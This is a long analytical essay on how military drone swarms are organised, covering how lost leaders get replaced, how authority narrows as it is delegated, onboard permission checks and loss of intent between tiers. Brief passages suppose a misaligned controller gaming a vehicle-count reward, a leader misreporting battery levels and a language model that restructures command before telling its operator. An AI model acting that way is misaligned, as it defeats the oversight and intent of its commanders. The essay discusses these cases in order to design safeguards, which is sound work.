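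Counting destroyed trucks would miss some of the most important errors, such as drones crossing a forbidden zone on the way to the right truck, or software guessing the human's meaning by luck. To catch these, testers would need records of what the human meant and of each entry the model made, so they could compare the two. AI Spectrum India lists thorough logs among the contest's requirements. According to Flaherty, Scout AI already uses a system that matches engineers' spoken notes from field tests with the vehicle's video and data, so they can find when something went wrong.

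Testers could then count misheard words, bad guesses, unnoticed conflicts, faulty instructions and unapproved changes separately, since these errors call for different remedies. Better microphones might reduce misheard words, for example, but would not prevent a bad guess about which boats are fast.

A guess may have no single right answer to compare it with. Two lieutenants given the coast order might also disagree about the radio silence. A fair test would give the same orders to a group of junior officers, record how each understood them, and count how often the software's interpretation fell outside the range of theirs.

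## Swarms of swarms and the replacement of lost leaders

An orchestrator can task a handful of machines one at a time, but a large force needs groups, mainly because the number of radio links between drones grows quickly. If every drone exchanges messages directly with every other, n drones need n(n − 1)/2 links, so the 60 lowest-level drones in the hypothetical force would need 1,770. If each exchanges messages only with its group leader, they need 60. With twice as many drones, direct communication would need 7,140 links, while communication through leaders would need 120 between the drones and their leaders.

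A swarm without leaders doesn't need all of those direct links, because drones can forward each other's messages, but it still has to track which drones can reach which. *Bio-inspired Integrated Networking and Control for Large-Scale Swarm* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the routing messages in such a flat network have to cover every drone, so they get longer as the swarm grows. The paper's scheme divides the swarm into groups in which every drone is at most two radio hops from a head. Members use a short-range channel, and the heads use a long-range one to reach each other. In simulations with more than 1,000 drones, the scheme cut communication by an average of 70.5%. It also packs flight data into the routing messages, so grouping probably accounts for only part of the saving.

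The drawback is dependence on leaders. If a group leader in the hypothetical force crashes, five drones lose their link to the rest, and if a carrier crashes, 18 aircraft do. If each of the 4 carriers and 12 group leaders independently has a 10% chance of being lost during a mission, the force will lose at least one of them on about four missions out of five. A drone at the bottom needs both its group leader and its carrier, so on average about 11 of the 60 would be left without a working chain of command. A large force therefore needs a routine way to replace leaders.

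### OFFSET, AMASS and AMORPHOUS

DARPA's OFFSET programme, which began in 2017, aimed to give small infantry units large teams of air and ground robots for use in cities. Its final experiment, at Fort Campbell in 2021, combined more than 300 machines from two contractors, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). "Swarm commanders" assigned tactics to the machines, with controls that included virtual-reality headsets, tablets and phones. One company brought carrier units that can launch, recover and recharge up to 80 drones automatically.

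Janes reports that DARPA asked the contractors to have one person control 100 vehicles in 2020 and 200 at the final event. DARPA's account of that event gives the total number of machines but not how many each person directed. OFFSET showed that people could assign tactics to large numbers of real robots, but not that software could divide one order among several swarms.

AMASS, short for Autonomous Multi-Domain Adaptive Swarms-of-Swarms, was meant to give different types of swarm a common command language across a whole theatre of war. DARPA posted a notice in November 2022 and took bids until February 2023. According to the notice, reproduced in HigherGov's *Autonomous Multi-domain Adaptive Swarms-of-Swarms (AMASS)*, thousands of air, sea and ground machines would attack the defences that an enemy uses to keep other forces out of a region. A common language reduces the number of translators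 needed, just as leaders reduce the number of links. If ten types of swarm each had to communicate with all the others, they would need 45 translators, one for each pair, but only ten if each type translated to and from a shared language.

DARPA expected to spend an initial $78 million on AMASS and hire one main contractor, according to The Debrief's *Pentagon Secretly Working To Unleash Massive Swarms of Autonomous Multi-Domain Drones* (2023). DARPA told the site that people would take part in the planning and that the software would have geographical limits, required confidence levels and permissions to obtain before acting. The software also had to "fail into safe modes" whether or not it could communicate. These were requirements for a system that did not yet exist. The notice was archived in September 2023, and no contract award or test result seems to have become public since. DARPA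 planned to classify the test scenarios and results, so the lack of public information does not show that it dropped the programme. It also said AMASS would inform later military programmes rather than become one, so the work may continue under other names.

L3Harris introduced AMORPHOUS in 2025 as software that would let one user direct thousands of machines. A user who divided an hour equally among 1,000 machines would have 3.6 seconds for each, so the user would have to give orders to groups. L3Harris (2024) had already announced that the Defense Innovation Unit had chosen its autonomy architecture for a swarm prototype, and that the system was in use for experiments. The system can use other companies' algorithms, which would help with mixed fleets. Its selection for a prototype is good evidence of the Pentagon's interest, but does not show that it works with thousands of machines.

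### Detecting a loss and choosing a successor

A drone can detect that its leader's signals have stopped, but it cannot directly detect whether the leader has crashed or a jammer or hill is blocking the signals. Engineers often program the leader to send a short signal at regular intervals and the other drones to replace the leader if several signals in a row fail to arrive.

Suppose a group leader sends one signal per second and interference blocks a fifth of them at random. If the drones act after three missing signals in a row, they will wrongly replace a working leader about 17 times in a 45-minute search. If they wait for ten, they will make that mistake less than once in 4,000 searches, but a group whose leader has crashed will go ten seconds without one. Jamming tends to block many signals in a row, so even ten seconds may be too short a wait.

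The simplest way to choose a successor is to give every drone a fixed place on a numbered list and have the next one take over. The drones don't have to exchange messages to choose a leader, but the next drone may be damaged, short of battery or behind a hill. In an election, the drones compare scores, such as remaining battery or number of working links, and the highest score wins. An election should find a better leader, but it takes several messages at a moment when radio contact may be poor. The surrogate nodes in 4D/RCS lacked a way to decide which vehicle takes over, and either method would supply one.

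### A hierarchy that rebuilds itself

A swarm can also rearrange its whole hierarchy around a lost leader instead of filling the one vacant post. Zhu, Oguz and colleagues built a system that does this in *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), and they call the robot at the top of a hierarchy its brain. Every robot starts as the brain of a one-robot hierarchy, with a map of the structure it should build. When two hierarchies meet, their brains compare a quality score, such as the number of robots in each hierarchy. The brain with the lower score becomes a subordinate of the other, and the software breaks ties at random.

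The winning brain gives each direct subordinate the part of the map below that subordinate. The subordinate recruits robots for its part, splits it and passes the pieces on, so places in the formation are delegated recursively. Each robot communicates only with its direct superior and subordinates, sending sensor data up and instructions down. If the brain fails, the nearest robot immediately replaces it and keeps the same structure and goals.

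Zhu and colleagues tested the system with up to 12 real robots, a mixture of quadcopters and small wheeled machines, and with up to 250 in simulation. In one set of simulations, each of 65 robots had either a one-third or a two-thirds chance of failing. The remaining robots reorganised themselves in all 100 trials. In another set, every robot lost radio contact for up to 30 seconds, and the swarm re-formed each time, leaving at most three robots behind.

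Building a large hierarchy from nothing was harder than repairing one. Swarms of up to 125 robots always formed within the 500-second limit. About a fifth of the trials with 220 or more robots ran out of time, even though the limit for the largest swarm was 25 minutes. A force that lost most of its structure at once might therefore need much longer to recover than one that lost a single leader.

The system can also give command to the robot that has the most useful information. In one test, a swarm reached a wall with two openings, and the robots had to choose the larger. The robot that first proposed the chosen opening became the new brain. In an army, the scout would normally report the opening to an officer, who would stay in command. In a search-and-rescue test, a brain sent part of its group to find a missing robot. The leader of the rescue party became a brain but lowered its quality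 score, so that it would yield command to the first brain when the two groups met again.

These were proof-of-concept laboratory tests in which nobody tried to deceive the robots. An enemy that imitated a robot and claimed a high quality score might be able to take over the whole swarm, so a military version would have to check who is making the claim.

The tests with real robots also showed a limit on replacing lost leaders. The wheeled robots depended on the quadcopters' cameras. When a quadcopter failed, some of the wheeled robots below it lost contact with the rest, even though their software allowed them to fill any post. Carrier drones have a similar problem. A group leader could take command by running a lost carrier's software, but if it flew much lower than the carrier had, its much closer radio horizon would limit its range.

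### Several coordinators at once

*sVIRGO* (Huang, 2026) avoids the wait for a successor by keeping several leaders active at the same time. The framework arranges drones in a virtual tree, in which ordinary drones fill every post above the bottom level in addition to doing their own work. One drone can be a worker, the leader of its cluster and a coordinator for the whole swarm. Each region typically keeps at least three active coordinators, which monitor one another. If the number falls below three, the remaining coordinators appoint the drone in their region with the best score for connections, workload or energy, without involving other regions.

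If each of K coordinators fails independently with probability p, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − pᴷ

If each coordinator independently has a 10% chance of failing (p = 0.1), the chance that at least one keeps working is 99.9% with three coordinators and 99.999% with five. But coordinators in the same region can fail together. If there is a 2% chance that one jammer disables them all, the chance that at least one keeps working cannot exceed 98%, however many there are. Huang recommends spreading them over different radio frequencies, which would help against a jammer that covers only some of them.

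Huang also underestimates how often a region would need new coordinators. The formula for average recovery time assumes that a region needs them only when all K have failed, but under the framework's rule, a region with five coordinators needs a replacement as soon as three fail. With p = 0.1, the chance of that is about 0.86%, more than 800 times the 0.001% chance of losing all five. If all five did fail, no coordinator would be left to appoint the next one. Huang reports no test results, so it is unclear how long an appointment would take or how coordinators would settle a disagreement.

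### Changing the form of command during a mission

In *Human-LLM Synergy in Context-Aware Adaptive Architecture for Scalable Drone Swarm Operation*, Sadik, Ashfaq and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the whole command structure when conditions change. A language model monitors a swarm in a disaster area and picks one of three arrangements. Under central control, every drone communicates with a mission control centre. Under hierarchical control, lead drones link the centre to the other drones. Under nested control, which the researchers call holonic, drones form teams with their neighbours, and these teams can combine into larger ones. The model tends to choose central control for small swarms with good radio links and nested control for large swarms with poor links and frequent failures.

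In the simulation, hierarchical control needed at least 14 drones and nested control at least 42. Below these minimums, the drones could not communicate. The researchers chose the minimums, which are therefore not evidence of how many drones real swarms would need. The researchers also set each drone's energy use at 10 units per round for flying and its task, plus an amount for communication that depended on the arrangement and, in two of the three arrangements, on the number of drones N.

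| Drones in the swarm | Central (10 + 5N) | Hierarchical (10 + 3√N) | Nested (10 + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | Too few drones | Too few drones |
| 14 | 80 | 21.2 | Too few drones |
| 42 | 220 | 29.4 | 11 |

The simulation added two drones per round and removed any whose battery was empty. The swarm never exceeded 20 drones under central control and peaked at 58 under hierarchical control. It reached 128 under nested control, but the drones could communicate only once there were 42 of them. The adaptive swarm reached 126 and kept every drone connected throughout.

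These results follow almost directly from the assumptions. A battery of 700 units lasts about 64 rounds at 11 units per round, and adding two drones in each of 64 rounds makes 128. A simple rule could also have made the choice in this simulation, with central control below 14 drones, hierarchical control from 14 to 41 and nested control from 42. A language model might be more useful when conditions conflict, as when a small swarm has poor links, but the simulation did not test that or include the loss of a leader.

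Sadik and colleagues sometimes say that the model helps the operator choose an arrangement, and sometimes that it changes the arrangement and then notifies the operator. The difference would matter a great deal in a military force, because a change from central to nested control moves decisions from the control centre to the drones, and an army would expect a commander to approve that beforehand.

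### A headquarters without a commander

Some designers want to do without a top leader. In a newer programme called DICE, DARPA is looking for ways to coordinate AI agents without a central controller. *Intelligent Three-Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms in Search-and-Rescue Operations* (Bychkov, July 2026) describes a design that comes close to this, although its hierarchy has a "Swarm Executive" above the groups. The executive consists of a shared task board and an auction. Each group keeps its own copy of the board, and the copies update one another whenever the groups are in contact. The groups then divide the work by bidding for it.

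A bid is the extra progress that one more unit of resources would bring, multiplied by the task's priority. For searching an area A, Bychkov gives the progress from y units as

1 − e^(−sy/A)

where s is the area that one unit can scan. Suppose two stretches of coast are the same size, with a priority of 1 for the northern one and 0.7 for the southern, and one aircraft can scan a quarter of a stretch. The first aircraft adds 22.1% to the progress on its stretch, the second 17.2% and the third 13.4%, because their paths increasingly overlap. The bids for the north are therefore 0.221, 0.172 and 0.134, and those for the south start at 0.155 and 0.121. Of five aircraft, three go north and two go south, and no commander has to decide on the split.

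A human operator can put tasks on the board, and the design gives those tasks precedence. But the swarm can also add tasks, and its strategic software can change the priorities. Doubling the priority of the southern stretch would send most of the aircraft there without a direct order to any of them, so whoever or whatever sets the priorities has much of the power that a headquarters would have.

The design keeps some leaders. Each group has a commander, and although the swarm has no single leader while all the drones are in contact, each part elects a local executive if the network splits. The separate copies of the board can then differ. Two groups might take on the same task, or one group's board might still list a task as under way after the other group has abandoned it. The software can merge the copies later, but it can't recover the lost flying time. Bychkov analyzes the design theoretically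 and leaves simulation and flight tests for later.

### Two leaders after a split

In the Argonne, rank settled who would replace Sergeant Early without a vote. Software can choose a successor just as quickly. A successor that runs the same program as the old leader should also be just as competent, whereas an army may have to replace an experienced sergeant with a less experienced corporal. But an identical successor has the same faults. If a false reading led the first leader to send its group over an air-defence battery, the next one might do the same with the same data. A corporal who had seen what happened to the sergeant would probably try another route. Whether a successor also inherits all of its predecessor's authority is a separate matter.

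A broken radio link is harder to handle than a crash because both parts of the group are still flying. The part without a leader chooses a new one, and two leaders then claim command. When a human unit is separated, the senior person in each part takes charge of it. When the parts meet again, rank determines who commands, with the date of promotion as the tiebreaker. In Zhu's system, the quality score determines who commands when two swarms meet. Neither rule prevents conflicting orders while the parts are separated.

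Huang's coordinators could make the problem worse. Suppose a jammer separates one of a region's three coordinators from the other two. Each side now has fewer than the minimum of three, so the pair appoints one more and the single coordinator appoints two. The region ends up with six coordinators in two rival sets, even though each set has followed the rules. Huang does not explain what should happen when the two sets reconnect.

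Computer engineers often prevent rival leaders by requiring a leader to have support from more than half of the original members. Two separate parts of a group can't both have a majority, so there can be only one valid leader, provided that a leader steps down when it loses its majority. In a group of six aircraft, a majority is four. If the leader crashes and interference then divides the other five into three and two, neither part can elect a leader. The three can't base the majority on the number of survivors, because they can't distinguish aircraft that have crashed from those that are out of range. Four carriers divided two and two couldn't elect a leader either.

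A designer therefore has to accept a risk of either two leaders or none, and the better choice depends on the task. Two leaders in a coastal search may waste some flying time by covering the same strip twice. Two leaders that can order attacks might send drones against a target after people have called off the attack, or into an area that friendly forces have entered. The software could let any local leader continue a search but require a majority before any drone uses a weapon. This would be one version of the safe modes that DARPA wanted for AMASS, but an enemy could then stop an attack by jamming the links between the drones.

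## Limits on authority as it is passed down

A drone that replaces a lost leader can start running the leader's program within seconds, but the rest of the group should follow it only if it also has the leader's authority. The extent of that authority depends on what the tiers above the leader could pass on. Armed forces and courts worked out rules for delegating authority long before engineers needed them.

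### What commanders can and cannot delegate

U.S. commanders hold several grades of authority over forces. The broadest, combatant command, covers organising forces, assigning tasks, setting objectives, training and logistics. The U.S. Army's *Understanding OPCON* explains that federal law reserves it for combatant commanders, who run the largest U.S. military commands, such as the one for the Indo-Pacific. They cannot delegate it, but they can delegate operational control, which includes assigning tasks and setting objectives, and tactical control, which covers directing a unit's movements for a particular mission.

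An officer can hold different grades of authority over different units. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025), the commander of a joint force usually gives the senior air officer operational control of Air Force units, but only tactical control of aircraft that other services make available. The Air Force recognises that these grades can be too broad or too narrow when communications are poor, and suggests a written order listing the specific powers granted. Its plans can also grant authority in advance for particular conditions, often for a limited time. Subordinates given too little authority may exceed it, and giving them too much can make operations chaotic.

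The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), its manual on mission command, tells commanders to judge each subordinate's ability and experience before deciding how much to delegate, and to identify the decisions they must make themselves. Commanders keep the authority they delegate and remain responsible for what their subordinates do. A colonel who lets a captain decide when to withdraw can still order a withdrawal or take back the authority to decide.

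Courts start from a stricter maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare*, or "a delegate cannot delegate." An agent chosen for her judgment can't hand the work to someone else unless the client consents, though custom or the nature of the work can imply that consent. The agent can also pass on tasks that need no judgment, such as delivering a document.

A further exception lets officials act for ministers, and governments could hardly function without it. In 1943, in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works*, the English Court of Appeal upheld the wartime requisition of a factory, although an official had made the decision instead of the minister. The court reasoned that ministers could not personally do everything the law assigned to them, so the official's decision counted as the minister's own.

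These exceptions fit the drone force fairly well. The maxim would not stop a carrier from relaying finished flight paths, which takes no judgment, but dividing a search does take judgment, so the carrier would need consent. A human who orders the mission controller to search 72 km of coast presumably consents to its dividing the work, because no single drone could do it all. That order much less clearly allows a group leader to recruit drones from another carrier. Designers can't leave the question for a judge to settle afterwards, so they have to state what each tier may pass on.

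### Attenuation as a chain of sets

Attenuation limits what a delegate can pass on to part of what it holds. Let A₁ be the set of everything the human permits the mission controller to order, and let A₂, A₃ and A₄ be the sets for a carrier, a group leader and a drone. Attenuation requires that

A₄ ⊆ A₃ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₁

where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. Each member of a set combines a place, a time and an action, such as taking a photograph at a certain point at 06:30. The table gives possible limits for the earlier coastal search.

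| Holder | Area | Time | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission controller | 72 × 10 km | 06:00–08:00 | Release drones, fly, photograph, transmit, follow vehicles |
| Each carrier | 18 × 10 km | 06:00–07:15 | Release drones, fly, photograph, transmit, follow vehicles |
| Each group leader | 6 × 10 km | 06:15–07:00 | Fly, photograph, transmit, follow vehicles |
| Each drone | 1 × 10 km | 06:15–07:00 | Fly, photograph, transmit |

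The controller can't fly or take photographs itself, but it needs permission to do both before it can grant that permission to others. Tomašev and colleagues propose separate "meta-permissions" to govern which permissions a delegate may grant, since a program can be good at a task without being a good judge of who else should do it.

If one aircraft crashes, the others need permission to enter its strip. The leader can grant that permission, because the strip lies within the leader's 6 km. If two crash, the group needs almost 49 minutes, but the leader's authority ends after 45. The carrier can extend that authority, because its own lasts until 07:15.

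Following a truck is harder because a group's leader can't permit a drone to follow it beyond the group's 6 km area, even if the neighbouring group could use the help. A designer could let each group fly 1 km past its boundary, but a truck travelling at 15 metres per second would cross that margin in 67 seconds. The carrier would have to respond within that time, and at the edge of the carrier's own area, only the mission controller could respond.

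Attenuation also doesn't limit totals. Suppose the human permits the whole force to break radio silence at most four times. The controller could pass a limit of four to every carrier, each carrier could pass the same limit to its leaders, and each leader could pass it to its drones. No delegate would have received more than its superior held, yet the 60 drones could transmit 240 times in total. To keep the total to four, the controller would have to divide the allowance and give each carrier one transmission. Each carrier could then give its transmission to only one of its three groups. If another group found the fast boat, it would have to break radio silence to ask for permission to transmit.

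### What the two papers prove, test and propose

*Overlaying Governance* and Tomašev and colleagues both describe limits on delegation between software agents, but only *Overlaying Governance* contains proofs and tests.

| Limit | *Overlaying Governance* | Tomašev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attenuation | Proof that agents stay within a human's access; a formal treatment of narrowing left for later | Proposal to pass on only what the subtask needs |
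| Expiry | Proof that access ends when no valid chain remains | Proposal that high-stakes access last only as long as the task |
| Revocation | The same proof | Proposal for automatic cancellation along the whole chain |
| Depth limit | A sketch, outside the main model | Proposal to limit which permissions a delegate may grant |
| Approval by several parties | A sketch that relies on a separate trusted check | Proposal for human or third-party approval of high-stakes access |

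The main proof in *Overlaying Governance* shows that a software agent working for people can open a file only if some human has access to that file, an unbroken chain of valid delegations runs from that human to the agent, and the agent is working in a part of the organisation that covers the file. Removing the last such chain ends the agent's access.

The proof compares an agent with the human at the top of its chain, not with the agent directly above it. Suppose Alice can open two folders in separate parts of an organisation. Her first agent works in one part and delegates to a second agent that works in the other. The second agent can open a folder the first can't, and all the proof's conditions still hold. A drone force with the same guarantee would stay within the controller's 720 km², but a drone might leave its group leader's 60 km². Full attenuation would need a further check at every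 handoff.

The tests measured speed on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest case, with 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 14 centimetres in 7 milliseconds. The average check took up to 2.2 times as long as it did without the agents, because some checks were much slower than the median. The times exclude radio delays. The design relies on a central authorisation service that every agent can reach, so a drone force would need to carry copies of the relevant permissions on board.

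A depth limit sets how many more times a delegate may pass authority on. With a limit of zero, the delegate must do the work itself, as the legal maxim requires. In the drone force, the human would give the controller a limit of three, which would fall to two for the carriers, one for the group leaders and zero for the drones. This would stop drones from recruiting others, but it would also stop a drone that replaced its leader from assigning tasks until something raised its limit.

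Requiring approval from more than one party can make a decision both safer and easier to obtain. Suppose each of three officers has a 1% chance of approving a bad request and an 80% chance of being reachable. If any two must approve, the chance of approving a bad request falls from 1% to 0.03%, assuming all three are reachable and their mistakes are independent. The chance of reaching enough officers rises from 80% to 90%. If all three had to approve, it would be only 51%. However, one jammer could cut off all three officers at once. Three copies of the same program would also tend to make the same mistake, so they should count as one approver.

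### Authority that lapses and authority that persists

Revoking a drone's permission requires sending it a message, which jamming can block. A permission that expires at a set time avoids this problem, because the drone only has to check the time. But if the permission expires too soon, the drone stops even though nobody has cancelled its orders.

Suppose each permission lasts 10 minutes and the carrier renews it every minute. When the link fails, a drone has between 9 and 10 minutes left. If the human then calls off the search, the drone may continue for almost 10 minutes. If the human wants the search to continue but the jamming outlasts the permission, the drone stops anyway. A 45-minute permission would get the drone through the whole search, but a cancelled search could also continue for up to 45 minutes. The lifetime of the permission therefore sets both the longest interruption a mission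 can withstand and the longest time a drone can carry out a cancelled order.

Human forces often give subordinates more authority when communications are poor. The U.S. Air Force does this so that lower-level commanders can keep the initiative. If authority instead lapses when communications fail, an enemy can stop a mission just by jamming the link. The Air Force can delegate in this way because the lower-level officer can judge whether the order still makes sense.

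Tomašev and colleagues suggest that when a task fails, software could automatically reassign it if it is reversible, but should stop or ask a human if it is both irreversible and critical. By the same reasoning, a drone's permission to photograph could last for the whole search, while its permission for an irreversible action could lapse within seconds of losing the link. The drone would also need to keep its permission to fly home or land after all its other permissions had expired.

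A drone needs a trustworthy clock to enforce a time limit on its authority, and a trustworthy position to enforce a limit on area. If it gets both from satellite signals, an enemy could send false signals that lead it to calculate that it is still inside its area with time remaining. An independent onboard clock would solve most of the timing problem, because even a cheap one drifts by only a fraction of a second in 45 minutes. Estimating position without satellites is much harder than keeping time.

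### Credentials for a replacement leader

When a group leader crashes, the drone that succeeds it has only an ordinary drone's permissions. It may operate only within a strip 1 km wide and may not assign tasks. If the carrier can reach the group, it can issue the successor new permissions. Otherwise, the group needs some arrangement made in advance.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that the original agreement name a backup, which would take over automatically if the first delegate failed to prove its progress by a deadline. In the drone force, the carrier could give the next drone on the list a leader's credential that becomes valid only when the leader is lost. But a leader that had only lost contact could return with its own credential still valid. The carrier could number the credentials and have the drones reject any credential numbered lower than one they had already received, but drones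 that had lost contact with the new leader would keep following the old one.

Stored credentials also give an enemy more to capture. If only the leaders carry a leader's credential, 12 aircraft have one. If a backup in each group also carries one, 24 do, and if every drone carries one, 72 do. The majority rule for new leaders would make a single captured credential much less useful, though it can leave a group without a leader.

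A valid credential does not show what program is using it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* therefore proposes tying an agent's identity to a secret key, a fingerprint of its model and a record of its behaviour. That could expose an enemy who replaced a captured drone's software but kept its key. But the paper's security model leaves out the protected hardware that could prove which program was running, so altered software might send the fingerprint of the original. The record of behaviour is harder to fake, but a drone on a 45-minute flight would have little time to build one.

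### Permitted orders that are still unwise

Permissions limit which orders a tier can give, but do not ensure that it chooses well among them. A group leader could send all six of its aircraft after one truck and leave the rest of its area unsearched without breaking a rule. A misaligned controller, whose software pursues a different goal from the one people intended, could do more harm. If its training had rewarded it for the number of vehicles it reported, it might send every group to photograph a car park. The permissions would allow this because the car park is inside the permitted area and photographing vehicles is a permitted action.

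An enemy can also exploit valid permissions. Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy if someone without authority tricks it into misusing the authority it has. For example, a decoy truck might draw a group of drones away from a real truck without the enemy capturing any drone or stealing any credential.

Tomašev and colleagues worry that as delegation chains get longer, a small misunderstanding at the top can pass through the whole chain unquestioned if each agent carries out any request that breaks no explicit rule. They want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to challenge or refer to a human. They do not test a way to do this, and in a drone force each challenge would take time and radio contact that the group might not have.

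Lower tiers also cannot detect some harmful plans. One group of drones could photograph a house, another could record when its residents leave, and a third could follow their car. Each task might look like ordinary reconnaissance, but together they would track a particular family. Only a tier with access to all three tasks could detect the plan, and that tier might be the one that ordered them.

The Air Force warns against reducing decentralised execution to agreements of the form "if this, then you can do that", because subordinates need room to adapt their tasks to the commander's intent. Most software permissions have that form. Broader permissions give a drone more room to adapt, but they also increase the ways a faulty leader can misuse the drone.

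### The reach of a faulty tier

A tier can give bad orders because its program has a fault, an enemy has captured it, or it is misaligned. How many aircraft it can direct depends on its place in the hierarchy.

| Faulty tier | Aircraft under it | Share of the force | Largest area it can grant under attenuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group leader | 5 | 7% | 60 km² |
| One carrier | 18 | 24% | 180 km² |
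| Mission controller | 76 | 100% | 720 km² |

If the faulty tier is itself an aircraft, it can also misdirect its own flight, which raises the totals to 6 aircraft for a group leader and 19 for a carrier. A flaw in shared software could affect more aircraft than the capture of one machine. If all 12 group leaders ran the same program, one bug could affect all 60 drones below them.

Adding tiers does not contain faults by itself. Suppose each of the 17 programs that give orders independently has a 1% chance of being faulty. A drone at the bottom has three programs above it, so the chance that at least one is faulty is about 3%. Across the force, an average of 2.1 aircraft would have a faulty program above them. If the mission controller directed all 76 aircraft itself, the average would be 0.76. The tiers make partial failures possible, in which one carrier goes wrong and the other three continue,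 but they also add 16 programs that could be faulty.

### Checks on each aircraft

Checking limits only at the top does not contain faults lower down. Suppose the mission controller checks its plan and sends it to the carriers, and then an enemy takes over one of them. Nothing below the controller would reject that carrier's new orders. A drone with enough battery for 45 minutes at 20 metres per second could fly 54 km, so it could reach any point in an area of about 9,200 km². If the drone checked its orders against the carrier's original permission, it would refuse to leave the 180 km² assigned to the carrier, an area about 50 times smaller. A check inside the mission controller might also fail if the controller itself were faulty.

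Each drone needs the whole chain of permissions to make its own check. Before take-off, engineers could load it with a code that verifies the human's digital signature. The human would sign the controller's permission, the controller would sign the carrier's, and so on down the chain. The drone could verify every signature and keep only what all the permissions allow. If a faulty carrier granted a larger area than it had been given, the drone would ignore the excess. The drone could make these checks without a radio link to the human.

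The check must also be outside the control of the tier that gives the orders. If a carrier could update the drone's checking program or replace its signature-verification code, a captured carrier could remove the limits. A change to the limits would need a new signature from whoever set them, which the carrier could relay but not forge. Computer-security engineers call such a check a reference monitor. It should examine every action, resist tampering and be small enough to test thoroughly, unlike the large model that may be interpreting the orders.

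*Overlaying Governance* describes a similar protection for office software. A malicious instruction hidden in a document may mislead the agent that reads it, but an agent with read-only permission still can't publish the company's code. The protection works only if the system checks every attempted action against the agent's permissions. Likewise, false data could mislead a drone's planning software without enlarging the area the drone is allowed to enter.

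An enemy who captures a drone can bypass its onboard check by replacing the hardware, although the other drones would still reject any orders from it that exceed its authority. A drone also cannot count transmissions by the rest of the force, or recognise that its task is part of a harmful plan. The upper tiers therefore need checks too, and a human has to set sensible limits in the first place.

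Public sources do not make clear whether any fielded drone force works this way. DARPA and Scout AI have described limits on authority for AMASS and Fury, but have not said whether each drone would check them independently. Many ordinary autopilots enforce a geographical boundary on board and have a set response to a lost link. But the boundary is usually a single limit that the ground station can change, and the autopilot does not check whether the program giving an order was authorized to give it.

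## How intent and information degrade between tiers

A drone can respect every limit on its authority and still do something the human didn't want if the order changed on its way down. Economists noticed the same problem in government offices and companies in the 1960s, and it became known as control loss, the share of a superior's intent that subordinates don't carry out because orders passed through intermediate levels.

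### Control loss in human organisations

Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), and Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), argued that large organisations drift away from their leaders' wishes even when nobody openly disobeys. Each official has some freedom in turning a general order into a more specific one. If each uses that freedom slightly differently from how the leader would have, the differences add up over several levels.

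Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, put this into a formula. Let α be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. Williamson assumed that α is the same at every level and that the losses multiply, so the share of the original intent left after k handoffs is

αᵏ

The model also assumes that every manager has the same number of subordinates, s, and that only the lowest level produces anything. A firm with n levels has sⁿ⁻¹ workers at the bottom, and its useful output is proportional to (αs)ⁿ⁻¹. Each extra level multiplies the number of workers by s but their output only by αs. Output per worker therefore falls as the firm grows, until adding another level costs more than it brings in.

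An order in the hypothetical force of 76 aircraft passes through four handoffs before it reaches the 60 drones at the bottom.

| α at each handoff | Intent left after four handoffs | Useful work, as a number of perfectly directed drones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 96% | 58 |
| 0.95 | 81% | 49 |
| 0.90 | 66% | 39 |

These values are illustrative, since nobody has published α for tiers of drones, but they show why designers might want fewer tiers. If the mission controller tasked the 12 group leaders directly and the carriers only relayed its orders, an α of 0.90 would leave 73% of the intent instead of 66%. But the controller would then have to direct 12 subordinates instead of 4.

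*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to chains of software agents. With an assumed loss of 3% per handoff, about 14% of the original intent is lost after five handoffs and about 26% after ten. It presents attenuation as a remedy, but attenuation limits the harm from a misunderstanding without preventing it.

A single α also doesn't show where an error happens. If 0.90 means a 10% chance of misreading the order at each handoff, an average of 39 of the 60 drones would still receive the right task. But if the mission controller misreads the order, all 60 get the wrong task, while a mistake at the last handoff affects one drone. The formula also leaves out repairs. A lieutenant who receives a poor order but knows its purpose can sometimes correct it, so some of the lost intent would be recovered at a lower tier.

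Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, replied that the effect of extra levels depends on how supervision works. They showed that the number of levels does not limit the size of the firm if employees cannot tell when someone is checking their work, but may limit it if they can. An employee who might be checked at any moment has a reason to work properly all the time, so monitoring and pay can offset much of the loss of control.

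Training can leave a program with goals that differ from its commander's, so unpredictable checks are useful for software too, even though programs don't slack off to save effort or work for wages. *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* (McAfee and McMillan, 1990) models a hierarchy in which an agent profits from information its superiors lack, and the resulting inefficiency depends partly on the hierarchy's length. A group leader has better information about its drones' batteries than the carrier does, but it would gain from misreporting them only if its training rewarded the result.

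### Evidence from teams of language models

The closest experimental evidence comes from teams of language-model agents that write software, search the web or do office work. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues studied records of such teams at work. They derived 14 types of failure from 150 records with the help of expert annotators, according to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026). The annotators' agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The full collection has over 1,600 records from seven software frameworks.

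The 14 types fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the work. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches these groups to places where a designer could add checks: the instructions to each agent, the handoffs between agents, and the test of the finished work. In the coastal search, these places would be the controller's task list, the handoffs down to the drones, and the report that the coast is clear.

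In the early version of the study, Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix the teams with clearer roles and better orchestration. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that these changes were not enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues, who expected that better models would not be enough either, because a badly structured organisation can fail even when its members are capable. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the frequency of each failure has probably changed. The study classified failures but did not measure how much intent survives a handoff, so it doesn't provide a value for α.

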